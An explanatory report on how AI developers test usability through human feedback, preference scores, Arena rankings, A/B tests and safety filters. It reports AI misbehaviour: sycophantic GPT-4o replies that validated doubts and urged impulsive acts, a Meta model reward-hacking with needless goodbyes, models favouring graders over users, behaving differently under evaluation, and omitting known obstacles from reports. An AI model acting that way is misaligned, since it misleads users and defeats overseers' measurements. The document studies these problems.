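# How frontier AI developers test whether a model is usable: human feedback, safety filters and metrics

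## What counts as a usable model, and what evidence do developers collect?

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before releasing a model, they test whether it gives people useful help and follows the company's safety rules. Testing continues after release, when users ask questions that no tester foresaw. Developers collect judgments from paid raters, experts and ordinary users, and they test what the model refuses and what the filters around it block. Numerical scores make up a growing share of the evidence, and other AI models now assign many of them.

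Usability here means how far a model gives its intended users correct, relevant and sufficiently complete help without needless obstruction. A response can meet part of that definition and fail the rest. Suppose a patient writes that she took two 500 mg paracetamol tablets an hour ago, still has a headache, and wonders whether she can take two more. Under British guidance she should not, because adults should leave at least four hours between doses. They should also take no more than eight such tablets in 24 hours and check that nothing else they are taking, such as a cold remedy, contains paracetamol. A response that only tells her to ask a doctor is safe but doesn't answer her question. A response that tells her she knows her own body best and can take two more now is wrong, though someone in pain may well give it a thumbs-up. Now suppose she had hinted earlier in the conversation that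 she wanted to hurt herself. A full and accurate account of what dose is dangerous would then answer her question as written but be unsafe. A rater who saw only her last message could not tell the two situations apart.

### How training shapes the answers

A language model begins as a base model, a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It can continue a document, but it does not reliably answer questions well. Developers train it to do so in a later stage called post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this stage. Engineers first train the model on examples of ideal responses written by people or existing models, which is called supervised fine-tuning. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and an update makes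 high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

Separate reward signals may track whether answers are correct, whether they are safe, and whether users like them. The weight given to each signal matters as much as the choice of signals. In the paracetamol case, a heavy weight on user approval pulls the model towards reassurance, while a heavy weight on avoiding harm pulls it towards telling the user to ask a doctor. OpenAI called the choice of signals a difficult question and said that each signal "has its quirks".

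Developers repeat this process over a model's life. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and, over the next year, released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness, each with new post-training. Its engineers often tried many small adjustments separately and then combined them into a single candidate, so a change that had looked good alone still needed testing alongside the others.

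### The written standards

OpenAI's main standard for judging responses is the Model Spec, a public document, first issued in 2024, that describes how its models should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the document's core, a "chain of command" that ranks instructions from OpenAI, from developers who build products on the model, and from users. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher authority. Hard rules, such as the one against helping to make a bomb, apply to everyone. Defaults apply unless someone changes them, so a user can set aside the default against abuse by asking for a mocking "roast".

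The Spec also treats obstruction as a fault. In one example, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and dwelling on the need to justify such a company ethically counts as a violation. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI had already committed to letting people explore and debate "without arbitrary restrictions", with guardrails against real harm.

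OpenAI wants each rule in its Model Spec to be clear enough that one reader can write an answer to a realistic prompt and another can tell whether the answer follows the rule. That makes the Spec testable, and in March 2026 the company released Model Spec Evals, a suite of scenarios meant to cover as many of the Spec's assertions as possible with a few examples each. OpenAI usually writes the Spec for behaviour up to three months ahead, so a model may fail a scenario because it has a defect or because the rule is newer than its training.

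Anthropic's counterpart for its Claude models is a constitution, which it replaced with a new version in January 2026. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reported that the new version relies more on principles and less on rigid rules, but keeps some hard constraints, including a ban on help with bioweapons. Anthropic uses the text directly in training to generate examples and rank responses. Yuval Shany criticizes the constitution as a public standard in an article featured in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. He argues that if Anthropic thinks the document is inaccessible to users and the public, it should have produced a version that suits them better.

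Anthropic and OpenAI also have usage policies, which govern what customers may do with their models, while the constitution and the Model Spec describe how a model should behave. Google's safety policies for its Gemini models list types of content the models should not produce, such as hate speech, instructions for dangerous activities, and medical advice that contradicts scientific consensus. Developers can easily turn such a list into pass-or-fail tests, whereas a principle leaves more to the grader's judgment.

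### The kinds of evidence

In May 2025, OpenAI published an unusually plain account of how it reviewed a new ChatGPT model before launch, listing four kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What testers do | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Run the candidate on fixed sets of prompts for mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Whether scores rose or fell; OpenAI treats them as a proxy for usefulness |
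| Spot checks and expert testing | Experienced staff spend long sessions talking with the model | Faults of tone or judgment that no dataset covers |
| Safety evaluations | Test responses to malicious requests and to high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide or health; for the most advanced models, also test for dangerous capabilities and have "red teams" attack the model | Whether the model meets the safety bar for release |
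| Small A/B tests | Give the candidate to a small number of real users | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use |

The paracetamol question could appear in all four, and each would measure something different. An offline health test with a reference answer would detect the wrong interval between doses. An expert might notice that the reply was dismissive. The version that hints at self-harm belongs in a safety evaluation, and the A/B test would record a thumbs-up for the wrong but reassuring reply.

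Some of this evidence carried more weight than the rest. Safety evaluations could block a launch, but OpenAI used its tests for hallucination (confidently stating made-up information) and deception more to track progress than to stop a release. It could also put good metrics ahead of expert impressions. In April 2025 it did so when it launched a GPT-4o update that some testers thought felt "slightly off". It withdrew the update days later for sycophancy, the tendency to please or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests. OpenAI then promised to treat behaviour problems, including those of personality and reliability, as grounds for blocking a launch, to add sycophancy tests, and to introduce an opt-in "alpha" phase in some cases.

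By late 2026 developers were collecting more kinds of evidence, mostly about safety. The older test sets had become too easy to show differences between models, so for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI reported results on production benchmarks, which are test sets built from difficult conversations in real use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which sets out the model's tests and safeguards, stresses that their builders chose cases that existing models handled poorly, so the error rates do not describe average traffic. Another method, Deployment Simulation, estimates before release how often undesired behaviour will occur in use, but OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviour rarer than about one message in 200,000. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week in spring 2025. If each of them had sent one message a week, a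 fault occurring once in 200,000 messages would have appeared 2,500 times a week.

Developers have changed what they test for, and when, because models now also work as agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools. The safety tests of 2025 dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI now also tests alignment, which here mainly means whether a model stays within the limits people have set for it when no one is asking for harm. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before OpenAI's own staff could use it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) goes further and calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In December, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) listed fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing,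 in which people try to bring out bad behaviour.

Six people from Apollo Research, an outside evaluation group, will work inside OpenAI for four months, with the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of their work (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that six models behaved differently in safety evaluations than in comparable real situations, and OpenAI is starting to track this gap.

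Developers still have to check whether a person got good help, and sometimes the same fault is both a safety problem and a failure to help. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the system card for the models OpenAI released in November, relays the finding that both were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. Safety staff see this as an honesty problem, but it also means incomplete help for a user who believes the job is finished.

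### The model and the system around it

People usually use a model as part of a product. The developer adds a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message) and often a memory of earlier conversations. Separate automated systems called safety classifiers scan requests or responses and block or reroute the ones they flag. Developers also monitor for misuse across conversations or over a long task. OpenAI states that its Model Spec describes the model and "not the entire product".

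Test results can come from the model alone or from the model with its system-level safeguards. OpenAI ran Astra's production benchmarks without those safeguards to check that the model's own behaviour met its standard. It also tested jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, without them, and noted that this measured only one layer of protection. The tests for users under 18 ran with the protections for teenagers in place. A reader who compares two results without checking this may be comparing a model without safeguards to one that has them.

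Scoring a model without its safeguards understates how well the product resists abuse, because classifiers would stop some of the harmful responses. It also misses the legitimate requests that the classifiers stop. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned customers that the model's extra safety checks might slow, pause or end legitimate work, including long-running tasks with no obvious link to cybersecurity. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the user may be able to review the action and continue. In the API, which other companies' software uses to call the model, the task stops. OpenAI also applies a stricter refusal boundary to accounts it considers higher risk. How usable the model is therefore depends on the product and the customer.

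### Feedback that both trains and tests

OpenAI used thumbs ratings as an additional reward signal in training the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, and also as a measure of success in the A/B test that helped to clear the update for launch.

A response's rating can be written as *r* = *q* + *a*, where *q* is the quality of the answer and *a* is everything else that pleases the person rating it, such as agreement or flattery. Training on *r* will raise *q*, *a*, or both, depending on which is easier to raise. An A/B test that also measures *r* will then show a gain, but not which part produced it. Recruiting new users for the test would reveal whether the model had learned only the tastes of the people in the training data, but not whether its ratings rose because of a weakness for flattery that the new users share with them.

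User ratings are still useful. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, as OpenAI observed, and real users have a wider range of needs than any expert panel. Even when a model has been trained on such ratings, the developer learns a good deal if they fall in the live test. A rise is ambiguous, so the developer needs a second measure that training did not target. OpenAI applied that logic to Astra's jailbreak tests by taking half the prompts from an attacker model it had not used to produce training data. For the paracetamol question, the equivalent would be having a pharmacist check the dose. In April 2025, OpenAI had no such measure for sycophancy among its launch tests.

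Automated graders raise the same problem. Apollo Research cites joint work with OpenAI in which models could increasingly favour a grader's preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement learning continued. If a similar grader scores the release test, a high mark may partly reflect what the model has learned about graders. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it was revising how it collects and uses feedback, to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That may well improve the reward signal, but a model trained on long-term satisfaction will still need a test that measures something else.

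## How are people's preferences turned into a score?

A thumbs-up rates a single response, and some users give one more readily than others. Developers therefore also collect preference comparisons, in which a person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. A strict rater and a lenient one may rate the responses differently but still agree on which is better. A statistical model then converts many of these choices into a score for each response or each AI model. Developers use the scores to train models, choose between candidate versions and advertise the one that scores highest.

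### Who compares, and what they are told

Two studies from 2022 describe the method. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains how OpenAI made InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. It chose them partly for how closely their rankings matched the researchers' and how well they handled sensitive content. For each prompt, usually one submitted by a customer, a contractor ranked four to nine responses. Each ranking produced six to 36 pairwise comparisons, so 33,000 prompts yielded hundreds of thousands of them.

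While collecting training data, OpenAI told contractors to put helpfulness first. For the final evaluation, it told them that truthfulness and harmlessness usually mattered more, especially in high-stakes areas such as medical advice. A blunt but slightly inaccurate reply that won under the first instructions could therefore lose under the second, so a preference score is hard to interpret without knowing which instructions the contractors followed.

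Anthropic gave its raters more freedom, largely letting them decide what "helpful" meant. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), it recruited workers mainly on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and vetted them by their writing. The workers chatted with a model and chose between two responses at each turn. In separate sessions, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response. The first round produced 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harm. The two qualities conflicted so strongly that a preference model (a network trained to predict raters' choices) trained mainly on one did much worse than chance on the other.

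Raters often disagree. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a second group that had supplied no training data agreed 77.3% of the time. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choices.

Suppose that every pair has a better response and that each rater picks it with probability *p*, independently of the others. Two raters then agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², so agreement of 72.6% implies that *p* is about 84%. A majority of three such raters would be right about 93% of the time. Extra raters therefore reduce the effect of careless mistakes, but they don't correct a mistake that most people share. If most raters prefer a response that wrongly says two more paracetamol tablets are fine, a larger panel will only make the wrong result look more certain.

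### From choices to points

The usual statistical tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each competitor a score and predicts results from the difference between scores. If *d* is A's score minus B's, then

*P*(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*))

This S-shaped curve is called the logistic function. Equal scores give A a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. A computer searches for the scores that make the observed choices most probable. Two models that have never been matched directly can still be compared through shared opponents, assuming that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A tends to beat C. The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change them.

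Training requires scores for responses that nobody has compared, so OpenAI trained a reward model, which takes in a prompt and a response and produces a score. For each pair of responses, the training penalty was −log(*P*), where *P* was the probability the reward model gave to the rater's choice. The penalty was 0.1 if that probability was 90% and 2.3 if it was 10%. OpenAI then used the trained model's scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. In a test on groups of raters whose choices were not in its training data, the reward model predicted 69.6% of their preferences, which made it nearly as accurate as another rater would have been.

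Published rankings usually give these scores in Elo points, a scale borrowed from chess. One Bradley–Terry unit equals about 174 points, and a lead of *D* points gives a win probability of 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)).

Suppose model A wins 60 of 100 comparisons with model B. The odds are 60/40, or 1.5, and multiplying their natural logarithm (0.405) by 174 gives A a lead of about 70 points. The standard error of the win rate is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or 4.9 percentage points, so the 95% interval for the true rate is roughly 50% to 70%, which corresponds to a lead of about 3 to 144 points. With 10,000 comparisons and the same win rate, the interval would shrink to about 7 points either side of 70. Both intervals assume independent votes, but several choices by one rater about one prompt are not independent.

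The score also depends on how ties are counted. Suppose A wins 40 comparisons, B wins 20, and raters call the other 40 equal. Counting each tie as half a win gives A 60% and a lead of 70 points. Dropping the ties gives A 67% and a lead of 120 points. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have removed cases in which people saw little difference. OpenAI encouraged contractors to mark ties but dropped them when training the reward model, and Anthropic discarded comparisons in which the worker had expressed only the weakest preference.

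### Voting in public

Chatbot Arena, a website that opened in 2023 and is now called Arena, applies this method to votes from the public. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of its voters, describes the procedure. A visitor writes a prompt on any subject and receives answers from two unnamed models, A and B, picked by the platform. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so that their reputations don't influence it.

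In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) analysed the first 240,000 votes and found that the crowd agreed well with expert raters. By early 2026 Arena had counted more than five million votes.

Arena filters votes before calculating scores. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, it removes conversations in which a user tries to make a model reveal its identity, limits repeated prompts, and excludes people with statistically unusual voting patterns. In May 2026 it also began counting votes from one-model chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. Those voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had been talking to. Arena added a term to the Bradley–Terry formula to correct for each bias.

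It corrects for style in the same way, as Arena's *FAQ* indicates. In simplified form, the log-odds that A wins become

(A's score − B's score) + *w* × (A's length − B's length)

with similar terms for formatting. The fit estimates the weight *w* along with the scores. It can separate length from quality because the length of each model's answers varies from one prompt to the next. If A beats B 60% of the time only because it writes more, the length term accounts for the 0.405 and the two models receive equal scores.

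This correction can go too far, because some long answers win by being more complete. It also adjusts only for features Arena has measured, so when LMArena, as the organisation was then called, noticed that newer models seemed more emotionally expressive than their predecessors, it built a separate "sentiment control". The correction changes the ranking but not the votes, so a developer that trains on uncorrected votes will still teach its model to write at length.

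### The ranking in late 2026

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's text ranking for the week of 16–22 November 2026 with 1527 points, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from a Chinese technology news site. Two more Gemini 4 models followed, with 1520 and 1513, and Meta's Muse Wonder had 1511. The formula turns these gaps into win rates:

| Lead in points | Expected win rate | Example |
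|---|---|---|
| 7 | 51% | First against second on Arena, November 2026 |
| 39 | 56% | First against 22nd on Arena, November 2026 |
| 70 | 60% | The worked example above |
| 301 | 85% | InstructGPT against GPT-3, 2022 |

The first-placed model would thus lose about 44 of every 100 decided votes to the 22nd. The leaders' scores also have margins of error, which IT之家 gave as ±6 points for first place and ±4 for second in August, when only four points separated them. Arena now publishes each model's rank alongside the range of ranks it could hold given those margins (*Arena's Ranking Method*).

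Claude Fable 5.2 entered the November ranking with 1503 points, the same score as Claude Opus 4.6, which had entered in February. Either Anthropic's progress in those nine months did little to improve ordinary conversation, or visitors' prompts are now too easy to reveal the improvement. Arena ranks models separately on the most expert-level 5.5% of prompts because these show clearer differences between models.

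The scores cannot show whether people are more satisfied than before. If every voter became more demanding, the gaps between models could stay the same while more people pressed "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* argues that voters' standards have risen. Many models on Arena are fixed versions, so if voters judge one more harshly over time, the model itself has not changed.

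### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model anyone could download, and advertised an Arena score of 1417, which put it second behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The programmer Simon Willison reported the ranking in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, then corrected himself because the score belonged to an "experimental chat version", not the model Meta had released.

LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that the answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that the model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). When LMArena added the released version, it ranked 32nd, according to a post cited in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain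 Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

Despite its headline, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted that the rules did not specifically forbid customized versions and that Meta had labelled the model "Experimental". Voters did prefer that model's answers, but their votes gave developers who downloaded Maverick very little information about the model they were getting. The two versions may have differed in more than style, so length and emoticons alone may not explain the drop in rank.

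### Publishing the best of many

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on Arena in the run-up to Llama 4. The researchers examined data from two million comparisons and argued that a few large companies gained an unfair advantage by testing many versions and publishing only the best score. They acknowledged that several of them worked at Cohere, which competes on the same ranking.

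Choosing the best score inflates it even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose a developer submits ten identical copies of a model. Each measured score is the true score plus a random error, because the number of votes is limited. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the highest of the ten scores will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the true score. The average gap is 0.6 standard deviations for two copies and 2.0 for 27.

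With 1,000 votes per copy against evenly matched opponents, the standard deviation of each copy's score is about 11 points. The best of ten will look about 17 points better than it is, slightly more than the gap between first and fourth place in November 2026. With 3,000 votes per copy, it will look about 10 points better than it is.

Singh and colleagues reported much bigger gains from a simulation, though one passage gives about 100 points for ten variants and another gives about 50 points for 20. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objected that these numbers depended on an arbitrarily chosen spread of scores. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in. LMArena is right about the size of the gain from luck alone, because gaining 100 points from ten variants would need a standard deviation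 of about 65 points, far more than sampling error produces at these vote counts.

But variants can also differ in how much voters like them. Singh and colleagues tested both identical and different variants on the live site. Two identical copies of a small Cohere model scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. LMArena pointed out that the margins of error, about 20 points each way, overlapped. Chance would often produce a gap of 17 points. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. That gap is harder to explain by chance, and if it reflects a real difference in voters' preferences, new votes will not remove it.

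LMArena sees no harm in such a gain, because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That defence works if the version voters like best is also the most useful, not just the most charming. Willison objected that a company that can hide its losing scores has an incentive to game the ranking, and that outsiders lose useful information about how its other versions performed.

The two sides also disputed access. LMArena said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit variants as capacity allowed. Singh and colleagues found no academic laboratory testing private models in early 2025. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, which developers can use for training. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training data from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test set drawn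 from Arena prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that an AI judge had scored this test, so the result does not show how much human votes would change. The result is still good evidence that a model can get better at answering the kinds of prompts Arena's visitors write without becoming more useful elsewhere.

Since September 2025, Arena has marked a score based on votes from before a model's release as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. This deals with the problem of a variant being chosen for release because it scored well by luck. Arena's policy in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still allows developers to test several variants and receive the results privately. Readers who see a high score cannot tell how many other variants the model beat.

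### What preferences can measure

People are good at judging whether an answer is clear, has the right tone and does what they asked, but worse at judging whether it is true. Bai and colleagues told their workers that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to check many facts. The workers often preferred responses containing web links that did not work, although they could easily have checked the links by clicking on them.

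The preference model trained on those choices had the same weakness. In one test, its most confident errors were all cases where it preferred a thorough, polished but misleading answer to an honest admission of ignorance. In the worst case, it strongly preferred an explanation of US presidential elections that gave the number of electors as 270, which is the number needed to win, instead of 538. The researchers had written that answer in a style unlike the model's, which may have made the error more likely.

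Raters judge answers better when they can see the evidence. On tasks such as summarizing a supplied text, 21% of InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's. A contractor can check a summary against its source, but checking advice about a paracetamol dose takes outside knowledge. Without that knowledge, the contractor can judge little except the tone.

Specialist work is even harder to check. *DSArena* (2026) extends blind voting to data science, where an AI agent cleans data, builds a statistical model and writes a report. A voter may like the report without noticing a mistake in the data processing behind it. DSArena therefore records the reasons for each vote, along with objective features of the report and of how the analysis ran, so that researchers can see what voters rewarded.

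The score also depends on who judges the answers. Of the 19 InstructGPT contractors who answered a survey, about three-quarters were under 35, and 44% were Filipino or Bangladeshi. A second group of OpenAI's raters ranked the models much as the first had, which suggests that the result did not depend on a few individuals. But both groups came from the same suppliers, so other people, such as older patients or practising nurses, might have ranked the models differently. Arena's voters are self-selected, so they may not be representative even though there are many of them.

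An average can hide such differences completely. A 60% win rate, which gives A a lead of 70 points, could mean that everyone slightly prefers A, or that 60% of people always prefer A and 40% always prefer B. In the first case, a developer loses little by shipping A to everyone. In the second, doing so would give 40% of users the answer they like less.

In June 2026 Arena launched a ranking for agents that uses both votes and what people do during a task, such as downloading the finished file, telling the agent it has made a mistake, or asking it to try again.

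## What do user ratings and live tests show, and what do they miss?

Arena's agent ranking combines votes with behaviour, and developers can do the same on a far larger scale in their own products. They can see who presses thumbs up or thumbs down, which answer a user picks when shown two, who asks for an answer to be regenerated, and who comes back the next day. They can also learn from the user's next message, such as "that's not what I asked". Most of these signals are ambiguous. For example, someone who regenerates a poem may have disliked the first one or may just want another.

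### Who bothers to rate

Very few users rate a chatbot's messages. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) studied "Love" reactions, hearts that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a message. About 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received one. The hearts clustered in conversations involving companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and people often used them to end a conversation warmly. Someone who checked a paracetamol dose and closed the app would usually leave no rating.

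The score can be distorted because most users don't rate answers. Suppose a chatbot satisfies 90% of its users, and 1% of satisfied users press thumbs up while 3% of dissatisfied users press thumbs down. Of every 10,000 answers, 90 get a thumbs-up and 30 get a thumbs-down, so 75% of ratings are positive. If a new version ends its answers with a friendly line that makes satisfied users twice as likely to rate, the figure rises to 86%, even though no more users are satisfied.

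Return visits can be measured even for users who never press a feedback button. Han and colleagues checked whether new users who sent more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. When the share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of returning were 8% higher. The same increase in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. These differences are modest. If half of new users would otherwise return, 8% higher odds means that 52% do. People who already like chatbots may be more likely both to send hearts and to return, so the correlation does not show that earning more hearts makes users stay.

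### What an A/B test can establish

An A/B test can separate cause from correlation because it assigns users to the old or new version at random. The two groups are then alike on average, even in ways nobody has recorded. If their outcomes differ by more than chance would explain, the new version caused the difference.

That guarantee covers only the outcomes the developer measures, and only for as long as the test runs. In the example of the friendly closing line, an A/B test would correctly show that the new version raised the share of positive ratings from 75% to 86%, but it would be a mistake to read this as a rise in satisfaction.

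Rare harms are hard to detect in a live test, even when the developer counts them. A new version might double the weekly rate of some serious harm from one user in 10,000 to two. If the developer tested it for a week on 100,000 people and kept another 100,000 on the old version, it would expect about 20 cases with the new version and 10 with the old. The standard error of that difference is about 5.5 cases, so a difference of 10 would fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Among ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, the same doubling would harm another 50,000 people a week.

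### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In this update, OpenAI combined the thumbs-based reward signal with other changes, such as better use of memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

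The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but the company says testers did not explicitly flag it during hands-on testing. Some expert testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI was also researching emotional reliance, but had not yet made that work part of its launch process. It therefore had only the testers' sense that something was off to weigh against the favourable results, and it launched the model.

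*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) later gave a more detailed account of the internal debate, based on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had made many candidate versions, and the one that did best in the A/B test was known internally as HH. Four employees said that users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to return to it daily. The Model Behavior team, which looked after ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. If they are right, some staff had identified the fault before launch, whereas OpenAI described only a vague unease.

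The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained immediately. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI also found more serious behaviour, such as validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt to reduce such behaviour, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

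OpenAI said that the earlier version gave more balanced responses. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version, a March update known as GG, was among the versions that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called too sycophantic. The company did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. An A/B test compares a candidate with the model already in use, so it measures only the difference between the two. Each update in a series could add a little flattery and still pass, and no single test would show the total increase.

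The first signs of trouble were emails that Altman and other OpenAI leaders received in March from delighted users, who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. OpenAI was then searching conversations for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, but not yet for psychological distress. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. These cases do not establish how often ChatGPT caused a crisis. But someone who talks to it for hours every day, convinced they have made a great discovery, would raise both its ratings and its rate of return visits.

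OpenAI promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B results looked good and the only evidence of a problem was a proxy measure or testers' judgment. It also said it would give hands-on testing more weight, improve its A/B tests, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

OpenAI still had commercial reasons to watch usage. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less validating, and some users found it cold. Four employees said that in October the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI's spokesperson defended tracking return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported a revolt among the model's remaining fans, although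 only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it daily.

### Training on hearts at Meta

In its accounts of the incident, OpenAI does not say how much weight it gave to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Han and colleagues published the weights Meta gave to user approval, so their study shows what happened as approval counted for more in training.

Meta first built a reward model called P[Love], which estimates the probability that a response will receive a heart. The team trained it on a million responses from real conversations, each labelled by whether the user had sent a heart. Because hearts are rare, the team raised the share of responses with hearts to 10% of the data. It then used P[Love] to score the answers of ten earlier chat models to the same 10,000 prompts. The models' average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts they had produced in live tests, so Meta could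 predict before a launch whether users would send more hearts. But P[Love] was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalized justified refusals.

The team then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model. They had the same weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) and differed only in the weight on P[Love]. Each version answered at least a million prompts in a live test.

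| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on P[Love] | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million prompts | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in offline tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The aggressive version received 28% more hearts, with a 95% interval of about 19% to 37%. The moderate version received 9.7% more, with an interval of about 1% to 19%. Both intervals are calculated as if every prompt were independent, but Meta assigned whole users to a version, and one user can send many prompts. The true intervals are probably wider, so the smaller gain could be due to chance.

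The goodbyes are an example of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. The aggressive version learned to say goodbye when nobody was leaving, and it did so turn after turn with one user who typed gibberish.

But the goodbyes can explain very little of the gain. If the extra two messages in every hundred were each twice as likely to earn a heart, they would add only about 2% to the total. Most of the rest probably came from the responses' more cheerful tone. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. It is much harder to say whether a more cheerful tone is a fault than whether repeated goodbyes are.

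The fall in helpfulness is also open to dispute, because the score came from a reward model trained on expert raters' choices. Han and colleagues argue that such raters may not share ordinary users' priorities, which could explain some of the fall. But one high-scoring response answered a greeting by wishing the user a wonderful day and closing the conversation, which neither group would find helpful. The team judged the moderate version the better compromise.

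### Do people prefer an assistant that agrees with them?

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that varied sycophancy directly, with 2,405 participants in total. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own for eight turns with a model that either endorsed what they had done or did not. On seven-point scales, those who talked to the endorsing model rated themselves about 1.0 point more in the right than the other group did, and were 0.5 points less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the model's answers 0.5 points higher for quality and were 0.6 points more willing to use it again. A developer who looked only at quality ratings and willingness to return would have chosen the endorsing model, even though it made people less willing to repair their relationships.

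The experiment compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, but developers usually choose between degrees of agreeableness. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested four degrees by giving the same OpenAI model different instructions. In the first study, 200 people discussed policy questions such as a four-day week. They rated the version told to put accuracy before agreement lower than the default, by 0.6 points for satisfaction and 0.8 points for respectfulness on five-point scales. The two versions told to be more sycophantic did no better than the default, which was already quite agreeable.

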